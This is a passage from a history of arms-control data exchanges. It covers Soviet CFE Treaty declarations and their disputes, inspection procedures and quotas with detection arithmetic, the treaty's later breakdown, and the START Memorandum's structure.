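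Soviet officials offered explanations for 560 of the 705 missing objects. They said that 120 regiments and battalions in Eastern Europe had already lost all their limited equipment, that the withdrawals had removed another 80 sites, and that the army had taken all such equipment away from chemical, communications and control units, eliminating another 360 objects. They attributed the rest to mergers of under-strength units and changes at training areas. Western experts suspected that the Soviet Union was also counting large bases as single objects where NATO would have counted several.

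A country could easily get a signals unit off an inspection list by taking away its few armored vehicles. Inspectors could then check that the vehicles had gone only through a challenge inspection, which the host could refuse. If the vehicles really had gone, inspectors would have found little to count there.

### Equipment moved east of the Urals

The largest part of the fall came from moving equipment beyond the Urals, where the treaty's area ended, and involved no false entry. The obligation to destroy equipment applied to what a state held inside the area at signature or when the treaty took effect, whichever was more. By the Soviet Union's own count, it had moved 57,300 tanks, armored vehicles and artillery pieces out of the area before November 19. About 36,500 went into storage and 20,800 to military units. Richard Kerr, the acting head of the CIA, compared the movement to the "Oklahoma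 land rush".

Moscow argued that it had announced much of this in advance. Mikhail Gorbachev had promised unilateral withdrawals at the United Nations in December 1988, and the new governments of Eastern Europe wanted Soviet troops out. Soviet officials added that the area west of the Urals had too little storage for the returning equipment and too few plants to destroy it all on schedule, and that units in the east needed better weapons than the economy could now produce. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had written to Secretary of State James Baker on October 13, 1990, with figures for the transfers. According to Koulik and Kokoski's account of the letter, 20,000 tanks were due to leave the area, of which the Soviet Union had destroyed, converted or exported 4,000. It planned to destroy or convert another 8,000 and use the rest to replace older tanks in the Far East.

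Western governments accepted that the transfers were legal. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament in March 1991 that the Soviet action was "not illegal under the treaty" but created a potentially threatening stockpile just outside the treaty's area (Hansard, 1991). Western governments worried that the Soviet army could store entire divisions' equipment there and bring it back by rail in a crisis.

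The condition of the equipment determined how serious this was. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that American satellites had found many of the weapons rusting in the open in Siberia, and that the Pentagon thought the Soviet Union would need two years to turn them back into a threatening force. Senior American generals also told the Senate committee that they did not consider the stored equipment a great military danger.

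The damage to the treaty was clearer. American officials had once expected it to make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 items, but by late 1991 the committee put the figure at about 23,000. With a July 1988 baseline, the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate 28,430 tanks. Under the November list, it had to eliminate only 7,544.

The Soviet reasons were probably genuine but incomplete, and the committee accepted several of them. It also thought that the Soviet defense establishment had wanted to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. Other armies had the same incentive. According to Koulik and Kokoski, the United States transferred about 14 percent of its tanks in Europe to Egypt and other countries, and therefore did not have to destroy them. That was roughly 1,000 tanks, compared with 16,400 on the Soviet side. The negotiators could have limited such movements by agreeing on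 an earlier baseline date or a separate promise not to move equipment during the talks. They did neither, so every government had 20 months' notice of the date its weapons would be counted.

### Items missing from the lists

The question of false entries concerned equipment that was still west of the Urals on November 19 but missing from the Soviet lists. American estimates first put this gap at 20,000 to 40,000 items, but by January 1991 US intelligence thought it was 2,000 to 3,000.

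Kerr explained the error that July, at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991). American analysts had built up their estimate of Soviet forces over many years, one piece of information at a time. This worked while the forces hardly changed, and the analysts could still follow the first withdrawals in 1989. But in 1990 equipment left so fast that they could no longer tell which units it had come from, and they in effect kept counting tanks that had gone.

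The Soviet lists did omit some items. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, testified that the Soviet Union had not declared about 1,000 aircraft, many of them apparently old machines stored in plain view at airfields. After discussions in the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's consultative commission, the Soviet Union added 100 to 200 of them to its lists. It maintained that the others were too old to meet the treaty's definition of a combat aircraft. Woolsey also had reasonably good evidence of some 800 undeclared pieces of ground equipment.

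Another group of roughly 3,000 items reached depots east of the Urals in the weeks after the signing. "We only know, sir, where it ended up," Kerr told Senator Joseph Biden. The items might have been inside the area on November 19, or already on a train east of the Urals.

The Americans had also seen about 800 items being destroyed in the area after the Soviet Union claimed to have disposed of them. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, thought these were among the 10,900 that Moscow had reported as destroyed or exported. Soviet officials had used the phrase "written off" in conversation. An army may well remove a tank from its records when it orders the tank scrapped, some weeks before anyone cuts it up, but under the treaty the tank counted until it was destroyed.

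The intelligence agencies' best judgment was that the Soviet figures showed what the government intended to have in the area by the time the treaty took effect. But the list at signature had to be accurate as of that day. Projected figures would have been nearly acceptable in one of the later December lists, which were designed to look ahead.

Koulik and Kokoski record three explanations that circulated in the West. The first was that the Soviets deliberately understated their holdings so that the transfers could continue after the signing. The second was that the army had meant to reach the declared levels in time and failed, a view that NATO's supreme commander, General John Galvin, seemed to share. The third was that officers in charge of the shipments had missed the deadline and falsified their reports. The second explanation fits the evidence best, because many of the missing items did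 leave or were scrapped within weeks, but the evidence does not rule out the others.

Additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1991) report were much harsher, holding that the Soviet Union had deliberately hidden about 18,000 items and committed fraud to obtain better terms. In these views, the United States should have calculated the Soviet obligation from its own intelligence, which would have raised the obligation from 19,670 items to 37,670.

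The principle that a state should not gain from a false declaration is hard to fault, but the figure of 18,000 had much weaker support. It came from the same agencies that had recently lost count, and they had already cut their estimate by more than half to reach it. The committee itself concluded that nobody would ever be able to confirm it. A practical objection was that if one party could replace another's declaration with its own secret estimate, the other parties could do the same, and the treaty would return to the unresolvable dispute over totals that had made the earlier Vienna talks fail.

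The Soviet Union was not alone in making corrections. Koulik and Kokoski note that the United States had largely written the reporting formats, and that the other states had agreed to them in the last few days before the signing. Germany and several other European countries soon had to fix what one American official called gross mistakes. By the end of the 90 days, in February 1991, these four states had changed their figures for ground equipment as follows:

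| | Tanks, November / February | Armored combat vehicles, November / February | Artillery, November / February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 20,694 / 20,725 | 29,348 / 29,890 | 13,828 / 13,938 |
| Germany | 7,133 / 7,000 | 9,598 / 8,920 | 4,644 / 4,602 |
| Italy | 1,912 / 1,246 | 3,591 / 3,958 | 2,222 / 2,144 |
| Czechoslovakia | 3,035 / 1,797 | 4,359 / 2,538 | 3,485 / 1,566 |

The Soviet changes added 683 ground items, 166 aircraft and 151 helicopters. Czechoslovakia's changes removed nearly 5,000 ground items from its count, close to half of the total. The treaty did not count weapons awaiting export if the quantity was in line with the country's normal practice, so relabeling equipment as awaiting export could lower the count without moving any of it. Czechoslovakia now planned to export some 5,560 items, including about 300 tanks for Syria. The United States and others doubted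 that exports on this scale were normal.

### Equipment reassigned to the navy and the rocket forces

The dispute that nearly stopped the treaty was also about labels. The Soviet military had transferred three army divisions to naval command. Coastal defense forces, a new kind of unit, now had 813 tanks, 972 armored vehicles and 846 artillery pieces. Naval infantry had another 120, 753 and 234. The Soviet Union did not count any of this equipment against its limits. It also left out 1,701 armored troop carriers that guarded the missile bases of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and 18 vehicles that belonged to civil defense. Altogether the dispute covered 5,457 items, of which the naval units had 3,738. (The committee's table gives 3,462 armored vehicles instead of 3,444, apparently because it counts the civil defense vehicles twice.)

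The Soviet Union openly acknowledged the transfer. General Bronislav Omelichev, the deputy chief of the General Staff, defended it in a newspaper article that Koulik and Kokoski quote. He argued that the mandate for the talks covered ground, air and air defense forces but excluded navies, so the treaty did not apply to the divisions, which now belonged to the navy. He added that the Soviet Union had begun to strengthen its coastal defenses in 1987 because the United States and NATO were far stronger in amphibious and naval forces. For the troop carriers at the missile bases, Soviet diplomats cited the treaty's exemption for internal security forces.

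The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the naval argument. Article III of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* counts all battle tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery in the area, apart from listed exceptions that do not include naval units. The information protocol also has a separate paragraph for equipment that a state's armed forces hold outside the army, the air force and the air defense units. The negotiators would have had little apparent reason to write that paragraph if only the army and air force counted.

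So the Western reading was much stronger. The dispute mattered even though the naval equipment was only about 6 percent of what the Soviet Union had listed. If a change of command could take a tank out of the count, a government could exempt as many tanks as it liked by ordering their transfer.

In December 1990 Woolsey flew to Moscow to meet the defense minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov. Yazov refused to consider any change, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". The Joint Consultative Group, which was supposed to hold two sessions a year, met almost every month from late November. All 22 states could record their objections there, but the group had no enforcement power and worked by consensus, so the Soviet Union could not be outvoted.

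The Soviet Union came under pressure because the treaty could not take effect until all 22 states had ratified it. In February the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Bush administration would not submit the treaty to the Senate until the Soviet Union complied with it. Other governments also delayed ratification. The corrected Soviet lists arrived in the middle of that month and again omitted the naval equipment.

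### The settlement of June 1991

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev exchanged letters in the spring. In late May, General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, brought new proposals to Washington. Baker and the new Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, reached agreement in Lisbon on June 1. Several European governments, including Germany and Poland, complained that two states were settling matters that concerned all 22 parties to the treaty.

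All 22 met in Vienna on June 14 to approve the result. In the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow accepted new obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty", which the other states then accepted as legally binding. This wording let the Soviet Union give way without admitting that it had misread Article III. The terms were these:

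- The Soviet Union could keep the equipment in its naval infantry and coastal defense units, up to the numbers it had there, but had to reduce its holdings in the area by the same 3,738 items.
- Of those, it would destroy or convert 2,985. Half would go inside the area, under the treaty's normal procedures. It could withdraw the other half, provided that it destroyed or converted an equal number of items beyond the Urals, where satellites could see the results but inspectors could not visit.
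- It would turn the remaining 753, all armored troop carriers, into look-alikes.
- The rocket forces could have up to 1,701 armored troop carriers, which would not count against the limits.

The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an American commentary, also notes that, unless the documents said otherwise, all equipment of a limited type would count from then on, whatever command it belonged to. That closed the loophole. In return, the naval units did not become objects of verification, so inspectors could reach them only by challenge inspection.

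A second document, the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), covered the equipment beyond the Urals. Delivered to the Joint Consultative Group on the same day, it promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces there by the end of 1995. Those 14,500 items were about a quarter of the equipment that had been moved beyond the Urals. The Soviet Union also promised not to store the withdrawn equipment in sets that could equip whole units. These promises were political, not legally binding.

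The settlement left the missing items where they were. The Senate committee attached a condition requiring the United States to keep asking what the Soviet Union had held on November 19, 1990, and to seek further reductions if the president found that any state had held more than it declared. The committee also complained that Moscow had never had to renounce its reading of Article III. Even so, the Senate approved the treaty by 90 votes to 4 on November 25, 1991 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 273*, 1991). The Soviet Union dissolved a month later, and Russia inherited the promise about the equipment in the east.

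Russia was slow to keep its commitment to destroy equipment east of the Urals. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* describes little activity in 1992 and 1993 and not much more afterwards. Six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that Russia could not afford to finish on time, and that the equipment was no threat because weather and neglect had already made it useless. In May 1996 the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to document the destruction, to leave the weathered tanks and armored vehicles on display with their hatches and engine covers open, and to let foreign experts come at their own expense to look at them before they were scrapped.

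## Inspections and yearly exchanges in Europe after 1992

The CFE Treaty took effect on July 17, 1992. The Soviet Union had broken up by then, and eight of its successor states had taken over its treaty obligations. An American inspection team landed in Moscow on July 18. The Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Inspection*, part of an American history of the inspections, describes the team's visit hour by hour. The Federation's *Protocol on Inspection* gives the treaty's rules for inspections.

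### From notice to signed report

The inspecting state had to give at least 36 hours' notice. The notice named the inspectors, the airport and the arrival time, but not the site. Lieutenant Colonel Guy White's team of nine, the most the treaty allowed, reached Moscow at 17:00 Greenwich time on July 18. A team could wait between one and 16 hours before naming its site, and White's notice had specified seven. At midnight he told his escorts he wanted to inspect Buy, about 400 kilometers away.

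Russia had no right to refuse. It had nine hours to get the team there, and could use up to six hours to prepare the site. The team arrived five minutes before the deadline.

The escorts then had to hand over a diagram of the site showing which areas belonged to which object of verification. The inspectors had half an hour to choose one object, and White chose the 22nd Central Tank Reserve Depot. The hosts then gave a briefing of up to an hour, in which they had to state what was there that day and explain every difference from the latest list. They had to say where any missing tanks had gone, and where any extra tanks had come from, when they had arrived and how long they would stay.

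If the count differed from the listed number by more than 15 percent, the inspectors could check such an explanation by going next to the place where the missing equipment was said to be, or to the site the extra equipment was said to have left. Russian inspectors used this rule in Germany that August. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First U.S. Escort Mission*, they came to an American barracks in Schweinfurt, learned that all its tanks had left for the Grafenwoehr training area, and followed them there.

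Inspectors could enter any building where the army normally kept listed equipment. The hosts could keep them out of rooms whose doors were no more than two meters wide. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Inspection Operations* explains that this was because no equipment covered by the treaty could fit through. The hosts could also cover sensitive objects and close off sensitive areas. If they did, they had to declare any tanks or other listed equipment inside and take steps to satisfy the team that there was no more.

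At Buy the team split into three groups and counted everything twice, agreeing each figure with the escorts before moving on. They found 254 T-54 tanks and 417 T-55s, but the briefing had listed 361 and 308. The two models have many variants and are hard to tell apart. The combined total differed by only two, which both sides attributed to an accounting mistake. The team also recorded serial numbers, although the protocol explicitly grants that right only for equipment that a state is destroying or converting.

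The report listed what the inspectors had seen, by number and model. The escorts had an hour to add comments and countersign. The two teams recorded any factual disagreement they couldn't settle in the report as an "ambiguity" for their governments to take up. White and his Russian counterpart signed 22 hours and 37 minutes after the inspection began.

### Quotas and the odds of catching a false entry

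The number of inspections a state had to accept was a percentage of its objects of verification. The other states could use part of this quota for challenge inspections:

| Period | Inspections a state had to accept | For a state with 900 objects | Of these, challenge inspections at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 120 days (the baseline) | 20 percent of its objects | 180 | 27 |
| Each of the next three years | 10 percent | 90 | 13 |
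| The following 120 days | 20 percent | 180 | 27 |
| Every year after that | 15 percent | 135 | 31 |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* explains why the inspection quota changed over time. The baseline quota was high so that inspectors could check the new lists. The quota fell during the three years of reductions because inspections to watch weapons being destroyed were not subject to a quota. It then rose again so that inspectors could check whether states had come down to their limits.

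How good were these quotas at exposing false lists? The arithmetic is the same as for the invented tank depots. If a state has $N$ sites, $k$ of them with false entries, and inspectors choose $n$ at random, they miss every false entry only if all $n$ sites come from the $N-k$ honest ones. The chance of that can also be written as a product:

$$P(\text{miss}) = \binom{N-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n} = \frac{N-n}{N} \times \frac{N-n-1}{N-1} \times \cdots \times \frac{N-n-k+1}{N-k+1}$$

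The right-hand side multiplies the chances that each false site in turn escapes inspection. With 900 sites, close to the 910 objects on the corrected Soviet list, and 180 inspections, the first false site has a 720/900 chance of escaping. If it does, the second has a 719/899 chance, and so on. Ten false sites all escape about 11 percent of the time, so the inspectors have about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. With three false sites, the chance is only 49 percent. With a year's inspections at the 10 percent quota of the reduction years, these chances drop to 65 and 27 percent.

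Each factor is close to 0.8 when inspectors visit a fifth of the sites, whether the state has 900 sites or 300. The chance of detection therefore depends mainly on how many entries are false, and a state that cheats should use few sites. If it hides 300 tanks by adding 30 to each of ten depots, it will probably be caught. If it adds 100 to each of three, it has about an even chance of escaping detection, although 100 extra tanks at one depot are easier to see from above. Inspectors also did better than random choice when satellite photographs gave them a reason to pick a site, as at Buy.

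*Quotas for CFE Treaty declared site inspections for baseline validation*, a study by Strait and Sicherman from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, treated the choice of a baseline quota as a problem in decision analysis. A library catalogue dates the study to 2008, but it was written before the treaty existed and discusses it as something still to come. In its analysis, the right number of inspections depended on policy choices. NATO had to decide how large a violation would matter militarily, how sure it wanted to be of detecting one, and what risk of a false accusation it would accept. It also had to weigh better verification against the intrusiveness of more inspections, and each ally had to decide how far to rely on the others' results.

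The risk of false accusation is easy to underestimate. If an honest site has even a 2 percent chance of showing a mismatch that nobody can explain on the day, 180 inspections will produce about three or four in a country that isn't cheating. A government that treats one mismatch as proof will accuse innocent states, but one that waits for several will miss some guilty ones. Sharing inspection results makes detection much more likely. An ally that made 45 of the 180 inspections and didn't see the other results would have only a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of ten false sites.

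### The 120 days of 1992

NATO scheduled 251 inspections in the East for the baseline and allotted 45 to the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American planners had expected to make between 60 and 150, but the Federation says German unification and the short Soviet list reduced the total, and the other allies wanted inspections of their own. To avoid scheduling conflicts, NATO gave each country three-day slots.

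American teams made 44 inspections in nine countries, 43 at declared sites and one challenge inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Baseline Reduction Inspections*, Eastern teams made only 23 of the 34 inspections open to them at American sites. Cost was probably one reason, since an inspecting state paid for its team's travel to and from the other country. Russia saved money by inspecting ten American sites in two trips.

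There is no overall figure for how often the counts differed from the lists. The Federation of American Scientists notes that there isn't even a complete record of the inspections before June 1994. The closest available measure is the number of disputes. The Federation reports that by November 1995, fewer than 50 of the more than 2,500 inspections of all kinds had led to one, or under 2 percent. But a count could differ from the list without causing a dispute, as it did by a wide margin at Buy.

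### Lists that were out of date

The latest Soviet figures for Buy, from February 1991, showed no tanks and 31 armored combat vehicles. At the briefing when White's team arrived, the figures were 996 tanks and 301 armored combat vehicles. The Russian officers explained the increase and supplied a list of when the extra equipment had arrived and where it had come from. The list went into the report.

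The figures were 17 months old because the treaty did not require new ones until 30 days after it took effect, and ratification had been slow. American data was just as outdated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Eastern Mock Inspections* describes an American officer warning in October 1991 that withdrawals and the Gulf War had already made the figures given at signature inaccurate.

New lists came out on August 14, 1992, while a Russian team was touring bases in Germany. At the Giebelstadt airfield, the Americans briefed the team from figures dated that day, but the inspectors had brought the previous set. Their leader accepted the new numbers and continued the inspection.

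For the first month, inspectors were often comparing what they saw with a figure that the host had given them an hour earlier. This was a weaker test than the treaty was meant to provide. A commander who knows that a team is about to count his tanks will give the right number, even if his government's list has been false for years. The arrival records at Buy partly made up for this, since anyone could compare them with the lists and satellite photographs of the depots that the tanks had supposedly left.

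### Redrawn site diagrams

The new lists also caused the most contentious problem of the baseline. Under the treaty, a declared site was everything inside an installation's outer boundary. A team chose one object of verification there, but could also inspect areas shared by the units, such as training grounds, storage areas and rail loading points. Only areas that belonged exclusively to another unit were closed to the team.

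According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*, Russia's new lists declared each unit a separate site, with boundaries that followed the roads, fences and buildings inside the base. The bases themselves had not changed, but their shared areas were no longer part of any site. Lynn Hansen, the American ambassador to the Joint Consultative Group, complained that the left side of one dormitory was in one declared site and the right side was in another.

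The new boundaries also gave the hosts more warning. Inspectors had previously named the site at the airport and waited until they reached the base to name the unit they would inspect. Under the new boundaries, naming the site also revealed the unit, up to nine hours before the team arrived. Hansen pointed out that soldiers could use that time to move equipment across a road into the next "site", where the inspectors couldn't follow.

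On September 4, Lieutenant Colonel Jan Karcz took a team to a motorized rifle regiment at Novyy to press the point. He brought several pages of argument in Russian and a map, made from overhead photographs, showing what the Americans considered the outer boundary. After two or three hours of discussion, the chief escort, Colonel V. Pavlenko, left to notify Moscow and came back with the same answer. When Karcz recorded an ambiguity, Pavlenko objected that the dispute was not about treaty-limited equipment. Karcz replied that the inspectors wrote the report. American teams recorded eight such ambiguities during the baseline.

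Russian diplomats in Vienna soon agreed to change the diagrams, but officers at the bases kept using the old ones. In early October, an American team was already inspecting a regiment at Naro-Fominsk when a French team asked to visit another unit on the same base. The Russian general in charge wanted to turn the French away because the treaty allowed only one team at a site. But his diagrams showed the two units as separate sites, so he had to let the French in.

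Russia corrected its lists in the exchange of December 15, 1992, and later inspections confirmed the change. Belarus and Ukraine did not correct theirs, and their escorts maintained that a state had the exclusive right to decide where its sites ended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue* records six more ambiguities that the United States had raised over access in the two countries by March 1995.

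None of these accounts reports that inspectors found hidden weapons in the excluded areas. Russian inspectors had a similar complaint at Rhine Ordnance Barracks in Germany, where Lieutenant Colonel Oleg Koptelov argued that an American facility across a small road was part of the same site. The Americans answered that it was a separate ammunition depot with its own fence, and that the road was a German civilian road. They probably had the better case, but the inspected party had again drawn the map. Koptelov also wanted to count American ambulances built on the chassis of the M-113 troop carrier, because a crew could quickly remove the medical fittings. That question was still open when the baseline ended.

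### The tank store at Urechye

The United States carried out its only challenge inspection of the baseline period on August 11, 1992, in Belarus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections* describes the target as a large holding of treaty-limited equipment missing from the 1990 data. An hour after landing in Minsk, Major Keith Oatman asked to inspect an area at Urechye that appeared to contain a tank store. Belarus took two hours to agree, and the team set out within another hour.

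At Urechye, the escorts said the tanks belonged to the 969th Central Tank Reserve Base, which Belarus was going to declare within days. The tank store was on an installation already declared as a site for a tank regiment and a reconnaissance battalion. The escorts let the team inspect the store, but not the areas of the other two units.

Belarus may well have been telling the truth, since the new lists were due three days later, but it gave this explanation only after the Americans had named the place. Belarus was not responsible for the original omission, because the Soviet Union had drawn up the 1990 list. Some or all of the tanks may also have arrived after that list was compiled, as tanks had at Buy.

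The inspection went ahead because Belarus allowed it. A state could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no limited equipment, but that assurance would have been difficult to give for a site where many tanks were stored. The area could be no larger than 65 square kilometers, so the inspecting side needed a good idea of where to look beforehand. Challenge inspections were useful for following up suspicions, which had to come from other sources, usually satellites.

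In April 1994 an American team used a challenge inspection to visit coastal defense and naval aviation forces at Arkhangelsk, which were exempt from ordinary inspections.

### Azerbaijan's declared excess

After the baseline, the exchange became routine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Changes in Europe Influence CFE Treaty Implementation* gives the parties' declared holdings as about 195,000 items in July 1992 and about 131,000 in November 1995, though much of the decline would have happened without the treaty. NATO opened its database of lists and inspection reports to the Eastern states, and by 1994 all 30 parties were using it except Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had been at war over Nagorno-Karabakh.

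Azerbaijan later became the clearest case of a state declaring more weapons than the treaty allowed. Scoop's *Corrected Copy* (2008), the text of an American diplomatic cable from Vienna, reports that Azerbaijan's latest declaration exceeded its limits by 161 tanks and 119 artillery pieces. A year earlier the excess had been 99 and 64. Its limits were 220 tanks and 285 artillery pieces, so it had declared 381 and 404. Its declared totals were still above the limits in 2010.

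The other parties could do little about it. Azerbaijan, like the Soviet Union before it, could block any decision in the Joint Consultative Group. A party that felt threatened by another's buildup could withdraw from the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification* explains, but it would then lose its own right to inspect. That left diplomatic protests and critical reports. According to the Arms Control Association, an earlier American report to Congress found Azerbaijan among the states in violation but judged the problems not "militarily significant".

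Azerbaijan probably had little reason to hide the weapons. Inspectors might have found them, and declaring them brought no penalty. Armenia's lists had the opposite fault. USC Dornsife (2020) reports that Armenia's figures were mostly within its limits, but left out equipment deployed with the army of Nagorno-Karabakh. Armenia could thus appear compliant on paper while Azerbaijan, on the evidence of its own declaration, could not. (Azerbaijan's reporting had other faults, and both countries restricted the times when inspectors could visit.)

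### The end of the CFE exchange

In December 2007 Russia stopped providing CFE lists and accepting inspections, a step it called a suspension. The dispute was over an adapted treaty, signed in 1999, that replaced the limits for the two Cold War blocs with national ones, and it had little to do with the accuracy of anyone's lists. NATO governments refused to ratify the adapted treaty until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022), Russia maintained that it had done what was necessary, and also objected that the treaty did not cover the Baltic states, which had joined NATO.

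For nearly four years, the other parties kept sending Russia their data. In the exchange of December 2008, 27 of the 30 parties handed over their data on paper, and the NATO members, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine also gave copies to Russia. They hoped to bring Russia back, but Russia received detailed lists of their forces and gave nothing in return.

In November 2011 the United States and the other NATO parties stopped providing Russia with CFE data and accepting its inspections, but continued both with the other treaty parties. Britain's *Conventional armed forces in Europe equipment holdings statistics* (2016) still listed the treaty holdings of British and other forces, but the lists no longer covered Russia's army, the largest in the treaty area.

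Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on November 7, 2023, during its war against Ukraine. The same day, the NATO parties announced they would suspend the treaty for as long as necessary, and the American suspension took effect a month later. The withdrawal and suspensions ended the yearly exchange as a working system, 33 years after the delegations first exchanged data in Vienna.

Two other European exchanges outlasted it. Neither has an expiry date, and both still apply on paper in 2026. The Vienna Document dates from 1990, and its current version from 2011. It covers the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which are supposed to exchange information on their forces each December, including the location of units and their main weapons. It is a political commitment and sets no limits on holdings.

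It also provides for far fewer checks. Each year, a state has to accept one evaluation visit for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits, plus three inspections of areas where military activity may be taking place. If a state reported 900 units and ten of the entries were false, 15 random visits would have about a 16 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 80 percent for a year of CFE inspections at the final quota.

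Russia kept supplying Vienna Document data after 2007. According to the 2008 cable, this data was "significantly less detailed" than CFE data, and Russia left out one type of armored vehicle that every other owner declared. By the end of 2023, Russia had stopped supplying this data too. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) has entries under the Vienna Document for Russia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

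The other surviving exchange is much closer to the CFE model. The Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, required the former enemies to negotiate limits on their heavy weapons. They signed a sub-regional arms control agreement in Florence in June 1996. It uses the same five categories as the CFE Treaty and requires yearly lists and inspections. Its parties are now Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia. Outside governments supervised it at first, but since 2015 the four states have run the exchanges and inspections themselves.

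## The START data base, 1991–2009

START, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on July 31, 1991, limited long-range land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers. Both countries were far above its ceilings, so the starting count mattered, as it had in the CFE Treaty. START's main limit was on warheads, which are hidden inside the noses of missiles. The negotiators therefore assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber, and counted launchers and aircraft. A launcher for the Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many its missile actually carried.

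A chart from the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, compares the starting figures with the ceilings. The US State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2005) gives the figures ten years after the treaty took effect. (Throw-weight is roughly the weight a missile can send toward its targets.)

| | Ceiling | US, September 1990 | Soviet Union, September 1990 | US, January 2005 | Russia, January 2005 |
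|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missile launchers and bombers | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,225 | 981 |
| Warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 | 5,966 | 4,732 |
| Warheads on missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,868 | 4,108 |
| Warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 | 0 | 618 | 0 | 456 |
| Throw-weight, tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 | 1,795 | 2,735 |

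These warhead totals are based on the counting rules and can differ greatly from the real numbers. For example, each of the 290 American B-52s without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry.

The Soviet Union's land-based launchers totaled 1,398, the same figure as in the SALT II data base of 1979, but START broke the total down by type and base.

### The parts of the Memorandum

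The list itself is in the treaty's Memorandum of Understanding. An American commentary on the Memorandum, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes four sections of totals and ten annexes:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and throw-weight for each type of missile, and warheads for each type of bomber |
| Section II | National totals under the main limits |
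| Section III | Missiles that count with fewer warheads than their type originally did |
| Section IV | Totals under other limits, such as those on test launchers |
| Annex A | Land-based missiles and their launchers, by base |
| Annex B | Submarine missiles and their launchers, by base |
| Annex C | Heavy bombers, by base |
| Annex D | Missiles at space launch sites |
| Annex E | Sites that a party has closed under the treaty's procedures |
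| Annexes F, G and H | Technical data on missiles, bombers and air-launched cruise missiles |
| Annex I | Museum pieces, each side's names for the weapons, inspectors' airports and other lists |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams and photographs |

The START Memorandum covered more of the two countries' nuclear forces than the INF Memorandum had, and it listed some places that inspectors had no right to visit. Like the INF lists, it used "NONE", but it also used a dash for a category that did not apply to a party and a blank for data that did not exist yet but would follow.

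The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* required coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is nearly two kilometers, so the coordinates were much coarser than those in the INF Memorandum. If two similar places were within a minute of each other, the party had to add seconds to distinguish them.

The parties also exchanged site diagrams. Each diagram had to be to scale, with a boundary that followed roads, fences or other visible features where possible. It had to show every building used for the declared items, and every other building meant for them and large enough to hold them, unless the doors were too small to let them in. A party that put up new buildings did not have to send a new diagram, but its escorts gave inspectors an updated copy when the inspectors arrived.

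The photographs had to be in black and white and show a measuring pole, marked in half-meter sections, beside the missile or bomber.

### From one base to the national total

*Last START data exchange*, a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, discusses the final list, which gives figures for July 1, 2009. In a comment below *Last START data exchange* (2009), a reader set out the deployed missiles at Teykovo, a base northeast of Moscow for missiles on trucks:

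| Part of the base | Launchers | Missiles | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teykovo-1 | 3 | 3 | SS-25 |
| Teykovo-2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Teykovo-3 | 9 | 9 | SS-27, mobile version |
| Teykovo-4 | 6 | 6 | SS-27, mobile version |
| Whole base | 18 | 18 | |

The nine mobile SS-27s at Teykovo-3 and the six at Teykovo-4 made up the national total of 15, since no other base had any. The national total for SS-25s combined Teykovo's three with those at other bases. Teykovo accounted for 18 of Russia's 608 deployed launchers and bombers. Each missile of either type counted as one warhead, so Teykovo also accounted for 18 of Russia's 2,683 warheads.

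The list also showed no launchers at Teykovo-2. Nine SS-25 launchers had left since the previous list, and the reader guessed that Russia was making room for the first launchers of a new missile, the RS-24.

The same list had 49 silo-based SS-27s, one fewer than in January. According to the post, one missile had probably been out of its silo on the counting date. The reader's breakdown supports this, because it includes one SS-27 at the Votkinsk factory that had returned from the silo base at Tatishchevo. A national total of deployed missiles would have shown the drop but not the likely reason for it.

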